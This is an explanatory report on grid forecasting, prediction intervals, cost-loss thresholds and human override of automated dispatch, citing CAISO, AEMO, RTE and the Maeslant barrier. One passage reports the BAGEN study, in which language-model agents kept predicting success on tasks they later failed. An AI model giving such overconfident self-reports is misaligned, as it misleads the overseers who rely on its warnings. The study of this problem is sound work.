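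Checks on forecasts offer no protection when the fault is in the program that uses them. On 10 August 2022 AEMO changed the software of its dispatch engine, which then calculated reserve requirements far larger than the reserve available. Reserve prices rose to or near the market's maximum in every region, according to AEMO's *NEM dispatch engine constraint calculation error 10 August 2022*. Even with perfect wind, solar and demand forecasts, the requirements would have been wrong until AEMO reversed the change.

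## Confidence thresholds and prediction intervals

A forecast that passes every input check can still be wrong, so the decision rule must specify how likely an event has to be before the system acts. Many rules use a confidence threshold. For example, operators of the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam use a probability threshold. The right level depends on how much harm false and missed actions would cause, and the threshold works only if the forecast probabilities match how often the events occur.

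### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose an action costs C whether or not the event comes, and prevents a loss L if it does. If the event has probability p, acting costs C and not acting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L.

If starting a spare plant costs €5,000 and a shortage would cost €100,000, the operator should start the plant whenever the chance of a shortage is above 5%. Just above that threshold, about 19 starts in 20 will turn out unnecessary, but starting the plant still costs less on average.

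The earlier formula for unequal costs gives the same answer, since a shortage that costs nine times as much as a surplus corresponds to a C/L of 10%.

The rule assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes that the operator cares only about average cost, so a company that could go bankrupt from a single blackout should act at a lower probability.

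The same forecast can justify one action but not another. A 9% chance of a shortage is high enough to justify starting the spare plant, but not paying a factory €20,000 to shut down for the evening, because C/L for that payment is 20%. Load shedding requires an even higher probability.

Forecasters can now give probabilities for more kinds of event. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) presents a proof of concept for predicting weather damage to local networks up to 96 hours ahead. A network company could use these forecasts to decide when to put repair crews on standby.

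### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Suppose a shortage occurs in one of every 1,000 five-minute intervals. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of the intervals with a shortage and in 1% of those without one. In 100,000 intervals, there are 100 shortages and the detector catches 95. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 intervals. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

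Whether the operator should act on an alarm with a 9% chance of being correct again depends on C/L: acting is worthwhile at a ratio of 5% but not at 20%. To make alarms worth acting on at 20%, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.38%.

The operator can do better if the alarms come with different probabilities. Suppose 60 of the 194 strong alarms are real (31%) and 35 of the 900 weak alarms are real (4%). The table shows the total cost over the 100,000 intervals, in thousands of euros, if each missed shortage costs €100,000.

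| Policy | Action costs €5,000 | Action costs €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Act on every alarm | 5,970 | 22,380 |
| Act on strong alarms only | 4,970 | 7,880 |

Acting only on strong alarms costs the least in both cases, even though it misses 40 shortages instead of five. A detector that outputs only yes or no doesn't provide the information needed to make that choice.

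Real weather forecasts show the same trade-off. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. It counts how often each one correctly forecast record heat over land in 2022, one to ten days ahead. For every 100 records that occurred, HRES correctly forecast 53 and gave 99 false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, correctly forecast 27 and gave 11 false alarms.

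Under the cost rule, the better forecast depends on C/L. HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but triggers 114 more actions, so it is cheaper if C/L is below about 23%. Aurora is cheaper between 23% and 71%, and above that ignoring both is cheaper. These counts pool very different places and forecast horizons, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a particular grid.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Biegert and colleagues statistically adjusted each model's forecasts before comparing them. They found that the AI and physics-based models contained roughly the same amount of information about extreme events and differed mainly in how readily they forecast one. After the adjustment, AI models were the most informative in most settings.

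### Two meanings of confidence

"The model is 90% confident" can mean that the model gives a shortage a 90% chance, or that it rates its own forecast as reliable, whatever that forecast is. A forecast of a 30% chance of a shortage can be very reliable if the model's data include thousands of similar evenings. A model can also forecast a 90% chance for an evening unlike any in its data, which makes that forecast less reliable.

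Confusing the two can lead to the wrong threshold. If the cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 5%, the spare plant should run whenever the forecast probability of a shortage is above 5%. A 90% threshold, though it sounds careful, would leave the plant off at probabilities of 10%, 40% and 80%.

A model's certainty is also only a number it produces. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), an article from a US national laboratory, describes an algorithm, trained on data from the eastern grid, that had a "confidence score" of 85%. Experts' own confidence estimates predicted some of the algorithm's behaviour that its scores could not.

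A probability forecast is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it indicates. An event should happen on about 30% of the occasions when the forecast gives it a 30% chance. If a model estimates a 4% chance when the true figure is 8%, an operator who acts only when the chance exceeds 5% will fail to act when they should.

A useful forecast has to be well calibrated and also separate dangerous intervals from safe ones. A model that gives a 0.1% chance of a shortage in every interval would be perfectly calibrated in the example above, but it would never trigger an action.

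Calibration varies between types of model. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) tested day-ahead forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. An older deep-learning model was overconfident, while Chronos, a general model trained on many kinds of time series, was much better calibrated.

### Building an interval from past errors

Many forecasts give a single number and no probability. An operator can still add a prediction interval based on the errors of earlier forecasts. *Split conformal prediction* does this with any forecasting model, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

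Suppose an operator wants an 80% interval for demand. It trains the model on older data, then runs it on nine later days that the model has not seen. The sizes of the nine errors, sorted from smallest to largest, are 20, 35, 50, 60, 80, 110, 140, 190 and 310 MW. With n errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the method uses the error at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 190 MW. If the next forecast is 3,000 MW, the 80% interval runs from 2,810 to 3,190 MW. A 90% interval would use the ninth error and run from 2,690 to 3,310 MW. A 95% interval would need a tenth error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinitely wide until the operator has at least 19 errors.

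The method works because a new error that comes from the same conditions as the nine old ones is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the interval contains the true demand. Formally, the errors must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely.

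Under that condition, the interval contains the true value at least 80% of the time on average, even if the forecasting model is poor, though a poor model produces wider intervals. This is an average over all the sets of nine errors that the operator might have collected. If the errors are independent, the true coverage from any one set of nine typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 999 errors, the typical difference falls to about one point.

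### What a good average can hide

A prediction interval can have the right coverage on average but very poor coverage on the days that matter. For example, an interval that contains the true demand on 92% of 355 ordinary days but only two of ten extreme days still has 90% coverage for the year.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, examined a standard regression model's 90% prediction intervals for British day-ahead prices in 2025. The intervals contained 89.3% of all hourly prices but only 6% of those above £200 per megawatt-hour, or about three of the 52 hours with such prices.

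Agrawal and O'Sullivan then tried a conformal correction on a neural network whose intervals had contained 12% of these high prices. The correction brought overall coverage to the target, but coverage of high prices rose only to 19%. The method pooled errors from all hours and moved each end of the interval by the same amount every hour, so it added no information about when a spike was likely.

A perfectly calibrated 90% interval could still have 5% of prices above its upper end. That is about 440 hours a year, and the 52 most expensive hours would tend to be among them, so low coverage of those hours doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. Better evidence comes from combining the network with the regression model and a *quantile regression forest*, which builds its ranges from actual past prices. With similar data, the combination raised coverage of the high prices to 65% without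 widening the intervals on average, so some of the spikes were predictable. However, the forest can't predict a price higher than any in its training data, so it would give little protection against an unprecedented spike.

If a price forecast gives a narrow range around £90, a battery owner's bidding program will sell the stored energy in the afternoon, and the battery will be empty when the price passes £200 in the evening.

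### Intervals that widen after a miss

Electricity data often violate the exchangeability condition. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) points out that demand changes with the seasons, jumps with the weather and becomes more or less volatile, all at the same time. Correcting for only one of these changes may not be enough. Demand models can also perform worse when conditions change suddenly, as *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes.

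Adaptive conformal methods respond by changing the interval as results come in. In the simplest version, the program adjusts the miss rate α that it uses to choose the interval's width:

new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ sets how fast the program reacts. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.005, one miss lowers α from 10% to 9.55%, which usually widens the next interval. Nine hits in a row bring it back to 10%.

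For forecasts one step ahead, this rule brings the long-run share of misses to the target even if the errors are not exchangeable. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026), a paper on a software package for these methods, explains that nobody has established the same guarantee for the simple rule at longer horizons. More elaborate versions, which adjust the width directly and track accumulated misses, have a long-run guarantee at each horizon if the errors stay within bounds. No version guarantees coverage on any particular day or in any given week.

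Wang and Girolimetto tested five methods of building prediction intervals from past errors. They used AEMO's price forecasts for New South Wales in April 2026, which looked up to an hour ahead and came without intervals. Over the whole test, the 90% intervals contained between 88.9% and 90.5% of prices, but coverage within rolling windows of 100 intervals varied considerably. The ordinary split conformal method, recalculated from the latest two days of errors, had the best combined score for width and misses, so the more complex methods brought no clear benefit that month. April was also a mild test because the highest price, A$204 per megawatt-hour, was far below the price during the South Australian shortage of 2017.

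Adaptive methods can adjust their prediction intervals only after outcomes have fallen outside them. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift*, a 2025 paper on this delay, tested three such methods on the insurer AIG's share price through the 2008 financial crisis. Their coverage fell sharply when the price collapsed and recovered only gradually. The paper's own method, which also revises its earlier predictions, kept coverage nearly constant. A grid operator should still be cautious about relying on it, because results on a share price give little indication of how it would handle a cold snap.

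### Setting the margin by its effect on the grid

A grid operator that sets its margin from an interval containing the true wind output 95% of the time may hold more than it needs to keep the grid within its limits. If the schedule also keeps the grid within those limits for some outcomes outside the interval, the operator is paying for more protection than it asked for.

*Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets the margin around a forecast by checking the resulting schedule. A *prediction set* is an interval for several quantities at once, such as the output of four wind farms. The scheduling program finds the cheapest plan that works for every outcome in the set, so a larger set requires more reserve and costs more.

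The method first learns the shape of the set from past data, including which wind farms tend to have forecast errors at the same time. It then tries different sizes on a separate group of 1,500 past cases. For each case, it works out the schedule and checks whether the actual wind output would have exceeded the reserve or overloaded a line. It selects roughly the smallest size that keeps such violations within the chosen limit.

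Stratigakos and colleagues tested this on a small grid with five connection points and two wind farms, and on a standard test grid with 73 connection points and four wind farms. The program scheduled reserve 15 minutes ahead. The table gives averages over six reliability targets from 70% to 95%, in percentage points above or below the target.

| Test grid | Set sized by | Wind output inside the set | Schedule stayed within limits |
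|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Coverage | 2.0 above | 11.5 above |
| 5 points | Decision | 16.3 below | 3.2 above |
| 73 points | Coverage | 4.2 above | 13.5 above |
| 73 points | Decision | 23.0 below | 3.1 above |

The decision-calibrated sets contained the true wind output much less often than the target rate, but the resulting schedules still met the target on average. In a comparison of the cheapest version of each approach, these schedules saved $0.93 to $1.89 per 15-minute period on the small grid and about $2,900 to $5,000 on the large one.

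Part of that saving came from lower reliability. On the large grid, the cheapest decision-calibrated version fell about 1.8 points short of the three highest targets. Another version met every target at a slightly higher cost. The usual conformal guarantee doesn't cover the new method, because a larger set can occasionally produce a schedule that fails where a smaller set's schedule worked.

The test also used five months of wind data in chronological order, with fixed demand and no plant failures. The excess protection that the method removes is wasteful in those conditions but might have helped on a day unlike the calibration data. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) also fits sets to the decision and warns that overly cautious sets can lead utilities to build equipment they don't need. An operator could use the tighter sets for ordinary error and hold a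 separate reserve for rare events, which would show the cost of each.

### Probabilities for record weather

Extreme weather caused or worsened several of the shortages described earlier, so the most important probabilities are often those of weather outside past experience. Many weather centres estimate these probabilities with an *ensemble*, a group of forecasts for the same time. If ten of 50 forecasts show record heat, the estimated chance is 20%.

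AI ensembles predict record temperatures better than many critics expected. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for land temperatures in 2022. When a heat record was broken, the actual temperature was above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble in 39% to 45% of cases, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For the AI model WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. Overall, records happened about as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted.

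A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble reduced its complete misses to between 9% and 16%. But the corrected version predicted about 40% more records than occurred, which meant more false alarms.

Every model looked worse when compared with measurements from weather stations. About half of the station records were above every forecast from the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. Power lines and towns are exposed to local temperatures, so the station figures are probably the better guide for infrastructure operators.

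*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) examined heat that passed the old record by at least twice the normal year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. In forecasts made two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred. If a forecast overstates the chance eightfold, a stated probability of 40% corresponds to an actual chance of 5%. Two AI models predicted such heat more than twice as often as it occurred, and two others only about two-thirds as often. All four AI models still scored better than the physics-based ensemble, which shows that a better score doesn't make a probability safe to put into a cost rule.

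These ratios come from only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. They also depend on which reconstruction of past weather is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found about 620,000 record-breaking cases in one dataset and 800,000 in another, with only 317,000 in both. An operator can't calibrate a threshold for record heat very precisely if the datasets differ this much on when records occurred.

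### Errors that come with high confidence

A confidence threshold can stop a doubtful forecast but miss a wrong one that appears certain, which a software fault can produce. The false zero forecasts in Australia in August 2025 had no intervals. Suppose the provider had added conformal intervals, and past errors at one solar farm gave a margin of 10 MW. If the farm was producing 80 MW, the faulty forecast would have been 0 MW with an interval from 0 to 10 MW. The interval would have been no wider than for a correct forecast, because the program calculates the margin from past errors and applies it to whatever number the model produces.

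A certainty threshold could even let the fault through and block a correct warning. When thick cloud is approaching, a sound forecast might be 30 MW with a range of 10 to 60 MW. A rule that accepts only ranges narrower than 20 MW would reject that forecast and accept the false zero.

Adaptive intervals would have reacted too slowly. After six misses in a row, about as many as the fault could have caused, the rule described above would have lowered α only from 10% to 7.3%. An ensemble can also fail if all its forecasts use the same faulty data. If a misplaced decimal makes demand look ten times too high, all 50 forecasts will show a shortage and the predicted probability will be 100%. No threshold below 100% would stop the system from acting on that prediction, and raising the threshold would mainly block correct actions.

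### Waiting is also a decision

Doing nothing when a forecast is uncertain has an expected cost of pL, where p is the probability of the harmful event and L is the loss it would cause. Waiting can still be sensible if a better forecast will arrive while there is time to act. Suppose starting a plant now costs €5,000. In an hour the operator will know for certain whether a shortage is coming, and could then prevent it with emergency power for €30,000. Waiting costs p × €30,000 on average, so it is cheaper than acting now if p is below about 17%.

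Without the emergency option, waiting risks the full loss of €100,000, and the threshold drops back to 5%. The right threshold therefore depends on which options remain. The last chance to start the idle unit at Pelican Point in 2017 came four hours before the shortage. To decide then whether starting it was worth the cost, the operator needed the probability of a shortage, which a central forecast doesn't give.

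## Human approval and override

A person can catch an error that passes every confidence threshold, such as a solar forecast of exactly zero at noon. Whether this prevents harm depends on how quickly the person reacts and what the system does in the meantime.

### Approval, veto and supervision

Under *approval*, an instruction waits until someone accepts it. Under a *veto*, it goes out after a fixed delay unless someone stops it. Under *supervision*, it goes out at once, and someone watches the result and can take over.

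Suppose dispatch software produces new targets every five minutes, and an operator needs three minutes to deal with a wrong set: 30 seconds to notice something odd, 90 to understand it and 60 to decide what to do.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets | Correct targets | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Never reach the plants | Arrive up to three minutes late | Plants keep their old targets |
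| Veto within one minute | Go out before the operator understands the problem | Arrive one minute late | The new targets go out |
| Supervision | Stay in force for about three minutes | Arrive at once | The new targets stay in force |

Approval stops the error but causes delays and extra work. If every check took three minutes, plants would follow outdated targets for more than half of each interval. A day has 288 intervals, so the checks would also take over 14 hours of work a day, almost all of it on correct targets. The one-minute veto is too short to catch the error in this example. Extending it to three minutes would give the operator enough time, but it would then delay correct targets as much as approval does.

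A serious fault is also likely to take longer than three minutes to handle. AEMO's staff took 38 minutes to order load shedding in South Australia in 2017, and the false solar forecasts of August 2025 lasted about half an hour. Australia's 35-second dispatch cycle is too short for staff to do more than supervise.

The arrangements also differ in what happens when a distracted operator doesn't respond. Approval then leads to a missed action, whereas a veto or supervision lets a false action through. Approval therefore suits load shedding, and a veto suits starting a spare plant. Longer-range forecasts make the choice easier. The storm surge barriers near Rotterdam and at Venice work with water levels predicted hours in advance, so a few minutes of checking matter little there.

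### A working veto in California

California's grid operator, CAISO, has let its staff block five-minute dispatches since 2011. Staff review each result before the instructions and prices go out, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) from CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring. They can stop a dispatch that relies on, for example, a faulty plant measurement or bad demand data. The software can also automatically block a result that exceeds set limits, such as when demand appears to halve in one interval.

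Blocked dispatches rose by about a third in 2025 but remained rare, at fewer than 90 in any quarter out of roughly 26,000 intervals. The count doesn't show how many blocked dispatches were wrong, or how many wrong ones the staff let through.

Staff can also block the software's orders to start or stop individual plants. In 2025, 63% of the orders they blocked in CAISO's own area were shutdowns. That preference makes sense because a shutdown is harder to undo than an extra hour of running.

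But a dispatcher who blocks an order to review it can accidentally make it impossible to carry out. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) describes this problem in slow-starting plants. Suppose a plant is due to stop at 10:00 and start again at 16:00, and must stay off for six hours between runs. If a dispatcher blocks the shutdown for ten minutes to check it, the plant no longer has six hours before its next start, so it has to keep running until 16:00. CAISO is considering making such shutdowns final unless the dispatcher separately orders the plant to stay on.

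### How often people accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. One way to measure it is to count how often people switch from a right answer to a machine's wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar test to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Depending on the group, they switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases.

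That experiment measured only errors in which people followed a wrong recommendation. It didn't test whether they would notice a problem the AI had failed to mention. Missing such a problem may be the greater danger for a grid operator.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Control-room operators could therefore be less likely to reject a faulty forecast if they can accept it with one click but must give a written reason to reject it.

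Experts may do better than these results suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested specialists on tasks that matched their work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had little reason to check the advice carefully.

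Grid operators resemble the specialists in that they know their system and have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. But they may see thousands of correct dispatches between two faulty ones, and a short experiment with frequent errors is weak evidence of how well anyone stays alert for that long. Evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology. Operators with less time to decide can investigate less, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how many extra errors result.

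People can also reject good forecasts. Suppose one forecast in 100 is badly wrong, and a reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong forecasts and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 forecasts, the reviewer stops 80 wrong ones and replaces 495 good ones. If the replacements for good forecasts are slightly worse, the review reduces total harm only if a wrong forecast does, on average, more than about six times as much harm as an unnecessary replacement.

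### Forecasts adjusted by hand

CAISO's staff have changed automated demand forecasts by hand for years. FERC, the federal regulator, approved written rules for the practice in its *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2019). According to the order, operators add or subtract megawatts before the market software runs if the automated forecast doesn't match what they see on the grid. They may be correcting an error in the demand forecast, or accounting for a broken plant or a wind farm producing less than expected.

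An operator who spots a faulty forecast can change it, or can let the software finish and then give individual plants different orders. Changing the forecast is usually better, because the software can still search for the cheapest plants and keep power lines within their limits. It also avoids having an operator order one plant to produce more while the software, still using the wrong forecast, tries to reduce output at others.

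Operators made these changes routinely, not only in emergencies. From April to June 2018, they adjusted the forecast in 53% of 15-minute intervals and 73% of five-minute intervals. The average change was about 1% to 2% of demand. CAISO analysts Bautista Alderete, Chen and Lehnman (2022) found that operators used adjustments consistently, and to a significant extent in the hour-ahead scheduling process.

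How much operators change the demand forecast depends heavily on which market it feeds. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring found that between 18:00 and 19:00 in 2025, operators raised the forecast by an average of about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market but only 430 MW in the five-minute market. If they were only correcting errors in expected demand, the two figures should be closer. Some of the gap may arise because the five-minute forecast uses newer data and needs less correction. But the monitor says operators also raise the forecast to have more plants available that can increase output quickly.

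Operators sometimes override a forecast that may be good. Many of the adjustments follow a pattern. In proceedings before FERC, Powerex, an electricity trading company, pointed to large increases every morning and evening, when demand minus solar output climbs fastest. Powerex argued that such regular changes could be hiding a flaw in the market's design. A random forecasting error would not normally recur at the same hours each day.

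The adjustments help push evening prices in the 15-minute market above those in the five-minute market, because the software has to find power for the demand that operators have added. The extra capacity can prevent a shortage if a plant fails at sunset, but the monitor doesn't estimate how many shortages the adjustments prevented, so its figures don't show whether 1,400 MW was too much.

Operators made some large adjustments in response to unusual conditions. In mid-March 2025, they added 2,500 MW or more in some midday intervals, when solar output was exceptionally low. A rule that banned large adjustments would have blocked these along with the routine evening increases.

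### Limits on the operator's correction

Operators often enter a correction in one large step, although the plants can't deliver it at once. In an example from FERC, an operator has 30 minutes to correct an imbalance but adds 500 MW to the forecast immediately. The software then tries to find all 500 MW for the next five-minute interval. If the plants can increase output by only 300 MW in that time, the software records a 200 MW shortage and can set a penalty price of $1,000 per megawatt-hour, even though nobody needed the full 500 MW yet.

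Since 2012, CAISO has used a "load conformance limiter" to prevent this. In effect, it reduces the operator's correction to what the plants can deliver in the interval. The last available offer then sets the price instead of the penalty. The plants still receive instructions to provide the 300 MW, so the limiter mainly protects the price.

The original version could also hide a real shortage. Suppose an operator had kept a 500 MW correction in place for an hour when a plant failed and left the market 200 MW short. Because the correction was larger than the shortage, the limiter would have treated it as the cause and removed the penalty price. The newer version uses the change in the correction since the previous interval. In this example the correction hasn't changed, so the penalty price stays. It also checks whether an earlier correction caused a shortage that has carried over. The newer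 version took effect on 27 February 2019, according to CAISO's *Imbalance conformance enhancements*.

The power sellers Powerex and NRG objected that an operator's correction might be more accurate than the automated forecast. They argued that if the operator was right to ask for 500 MW and only 300 MW was available, the shortage was real and the price should reflect it. High prices reward owners of plants that can respond quickly, and a committee that advises CAISO had found that the limiter lowered real-time prices by about $5 per megawatt-hour over three months in 2016. CAISO's market monitor expected little effect on average prices in California under 2018 conditions, because the last available offers were usually close to $1,000 anyway. FERC sided with CAISO, reasoning that the limiter would act only when the grid didn't need the extra supply in that interval.

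The dispute is hard to settle because the limiter can check whether plants can deliver a correction, but not whether the operator was right to make it. If an operator adds 1,400 MW without good reason and the plants can supply it, the limiter passes the full amount.

### Buying reserve openly

A day ahead, CAISO checks whether the market has scheduled enough plants to meet CAISO's demand forecast. Operators can also raise that forecast, in effect adding a safety margin. In 2025 they chose the size of the increase each day with the help of a statistical estimate of how far demand minus wind and solar output might exceed the forecast. They added nothing on 52% of days, and covered the 50th percentile of the estimate on 33%, the 75th on 11% and the 97.5th on 4%.

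On 1 May 2026 CAISO introduced a separate product, *imbalance reserve*, through which the market itself buys much of this protection. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, found that operators made no day-ahead adjustments in May and adjusted the forecast on only two days in June. In July the average adjustment was 125 MW, down from 835 MW a year earlier.

CAISO (2026) credits the new reserve with making adjustments rarer and smaller. That is probably right, but the reserve can't have caused the whole decline, because day-ahead adjustments were already minimal between October 2025 and January 2026, before it existed. CAISO had been improving its procedures, and winter evenings also differ from July evenings. The best comparison would need a full year with the reserve in place.

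The reserve cost about $10.6 million in its first three months, across CAISO and two neighbouring areas. This figure can't be compared directly with the cost of the old adjustments, much of which was hidden. Before May, most plants scheduled in the day-ahead check had to offer their capacity at zero, so they weren't paid for it. An open reserve at least keeps the margin out of the demand forecast and makes its price visible.

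CAISO is also trying to reduce the adjustments made closer to real time. A trial that began in late December 2025 significantly reduced hour-ahead adjustments, and CAISO says that making fewer adjustments has lowered costs, though it doesn't say by how much.

### An agent that has to ask for help

Supervision would be easier if the software warned a person before it failed. RTE, the French grid operator, held a competition on this in 2021 with 100 participants. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe the rules in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. Each AI agent ran a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios in five-minute steps. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a power line for two to eight hours. The agent could switch lines on or off, rearrange connections or change plant output, and it failed if any customer lost power.

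If an agent predicted that it would fail, it was supposed to raise an alarm and name which of three areas was in trouble. Too many alarms exhaust a person's attention, but a person who hardly ever has to intervene loses track of the grid and can't take over quickly. To avoid both problems, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" of at most three alarms. Each alarm reduced the budget by one, and the budget recovered by 1.5 alarms a day.

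An alarm counted only if it came more than ten minutes and less than an hour before the failure. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because an operator would then have time to study the problem. An agent that survived a scenario received 100 points for alarms. One that failed without a valid alarm lost 200. For a failure with a valid alarm, the score was

100 × [1 − ((t − 35) / 25)²] × F,

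where t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 45 minutes ahead earned 84 points with the right area and 56 with the wrong one. (The formula appears in the paper without the square, but the published scores fit only the squared version.) Alarms made up 30% of the final score and the cost of running the grid made up 70%.

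The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Judging by the individual scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area. In the winner's other three failures, the closest alarm came ten minutes before the collapse, which was too late to count. Failures without a usable warning often came soon after the opponent disconnected an important line.

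The winner also raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the test. An operator would have received about 16 alarms for each failure with a useful warning. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, because the agent could have been in real danger and then recovered. Even so, the operator might start to ignore the alarms.

Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one power line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with an agent that tried to fix problems. A more elaborate rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. The passive agent's failures were easy to predict because an overload usually led to collapse. The active agent solved many of the obvious problems, so its remaining failures were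 harder to predict. Improving a controller may therefore make it harder to know when a person should take over.

The competition had no human operators. Its attention budget is a simple formula, and nobody tested whether a person given an alarm 35 minutes ahead could have kept the grid running. The competition measured whether software can give a timely warning, which is necessary for supervision but not sufficient.

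Later designs give people more control. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) proposes an assistant that suggests actions and estimates their effects, but an operator has to confirm an action before it reaches the grid. The assistant produces its suggestions in less than three seconds, so nearly all of the delay would come from the operator. AI4REALNET, a European research project that includes RTE, studies cooperation between people and AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control.

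Recognising failure early remains difficult for newer kinds of AI too. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether agents based on language models could predict running out of budget before finishing a task. On tasks they later failed, the agents still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. The tasks, which included a box-pushing puzzle, did not involve power grids, but a warning that late would have been little use to RTE's imaginary operator.

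### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirement from 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirement applies to AI that serves as a safety component in, for example, the supply of electricity, gas or water. An ordinary demand forecast may therefore not be covered, even if it affects every power plant's instructions.

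The Act requires developers of covered systems to let a person understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The people overseeing the system must also know about automation bias. The Act doesn't require approval of every instruction, so supervision with a working stop control could be enough. But the oversight has to be effective, and it is hard to call a stop button effective if the harm is complete before anyone can press it.

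Many existing systems will be exempt at first. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in use before the December 2027 date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities face a separate requirement. An operator could therefore keep an old forecasting system for years without meeting the new oversight duties. The exemption may also discourage improvements, because a major redesign would end it.

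The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies on AI in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), which is voluntary in the United States, recommends human oversight and ways for a system to fail safely. It leaves responsibility for safety with the people who operate the equipment. The override that Gartner recommends fits this approach, but neither document legally requires operators to install one.

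On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission plans to judge whether those policies are adequate. Its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions influencing "real or virtual environments", so a forecasting model can count even if a person makes the final decision. If the lists record who can stop each system and how quickly, the commission will be able to tell whether the override is usable in practice.

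## Storm surge barriers that close on a forecast

The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam and the MOSE barrier at Venice protect cities from storm tides, and both have to start closing before the high water arrives. A computer decides when to close the Maeslant barrier, though staff can step in, while people make the decision for MOSE. The Maeslant barrier closed as planned in December 2023. MOSE stayed open on 8 December 2020, and Venice flooded.

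### The decision computer at Rotterdam

The Maeslant barrier has two gates, each 210 metres wide, which rest in docks on either bank of Rotterdam's shipping channel to the North Sea. To close the channel, the gates float out, fill with water and sink to the bottom. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, it closes automatically when the predicted water level exceeds 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, further inland. Both levels are relative to NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level.

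The computer, called BOS, responds in stages set by the forecast water level, according to *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier maintenance* (Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues, 2025). Above 230 cm the system switches from rest to operation, at 260 cm the team comes to the barrier, and above 300 cm the gates close. The barrier closes without human action, but the team supervises and can take over if BOS fails or seems about to make a wrong decision.

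According to Mooyaart's *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (2025), the designers chose full automation to avoid human error. Their contract allowed at most one failure to close in 1,000 attempts, but a new analysis in 2003 estimated the rate at about one in ten. The original estimate had used a single failure probability for all the software. The new analysis used a separate probability for each software task, and even the smallest of these was higher than the original figure for all the software. The designers had also assumed a higher standard of safety management than Rijkswaterstaat had in place.

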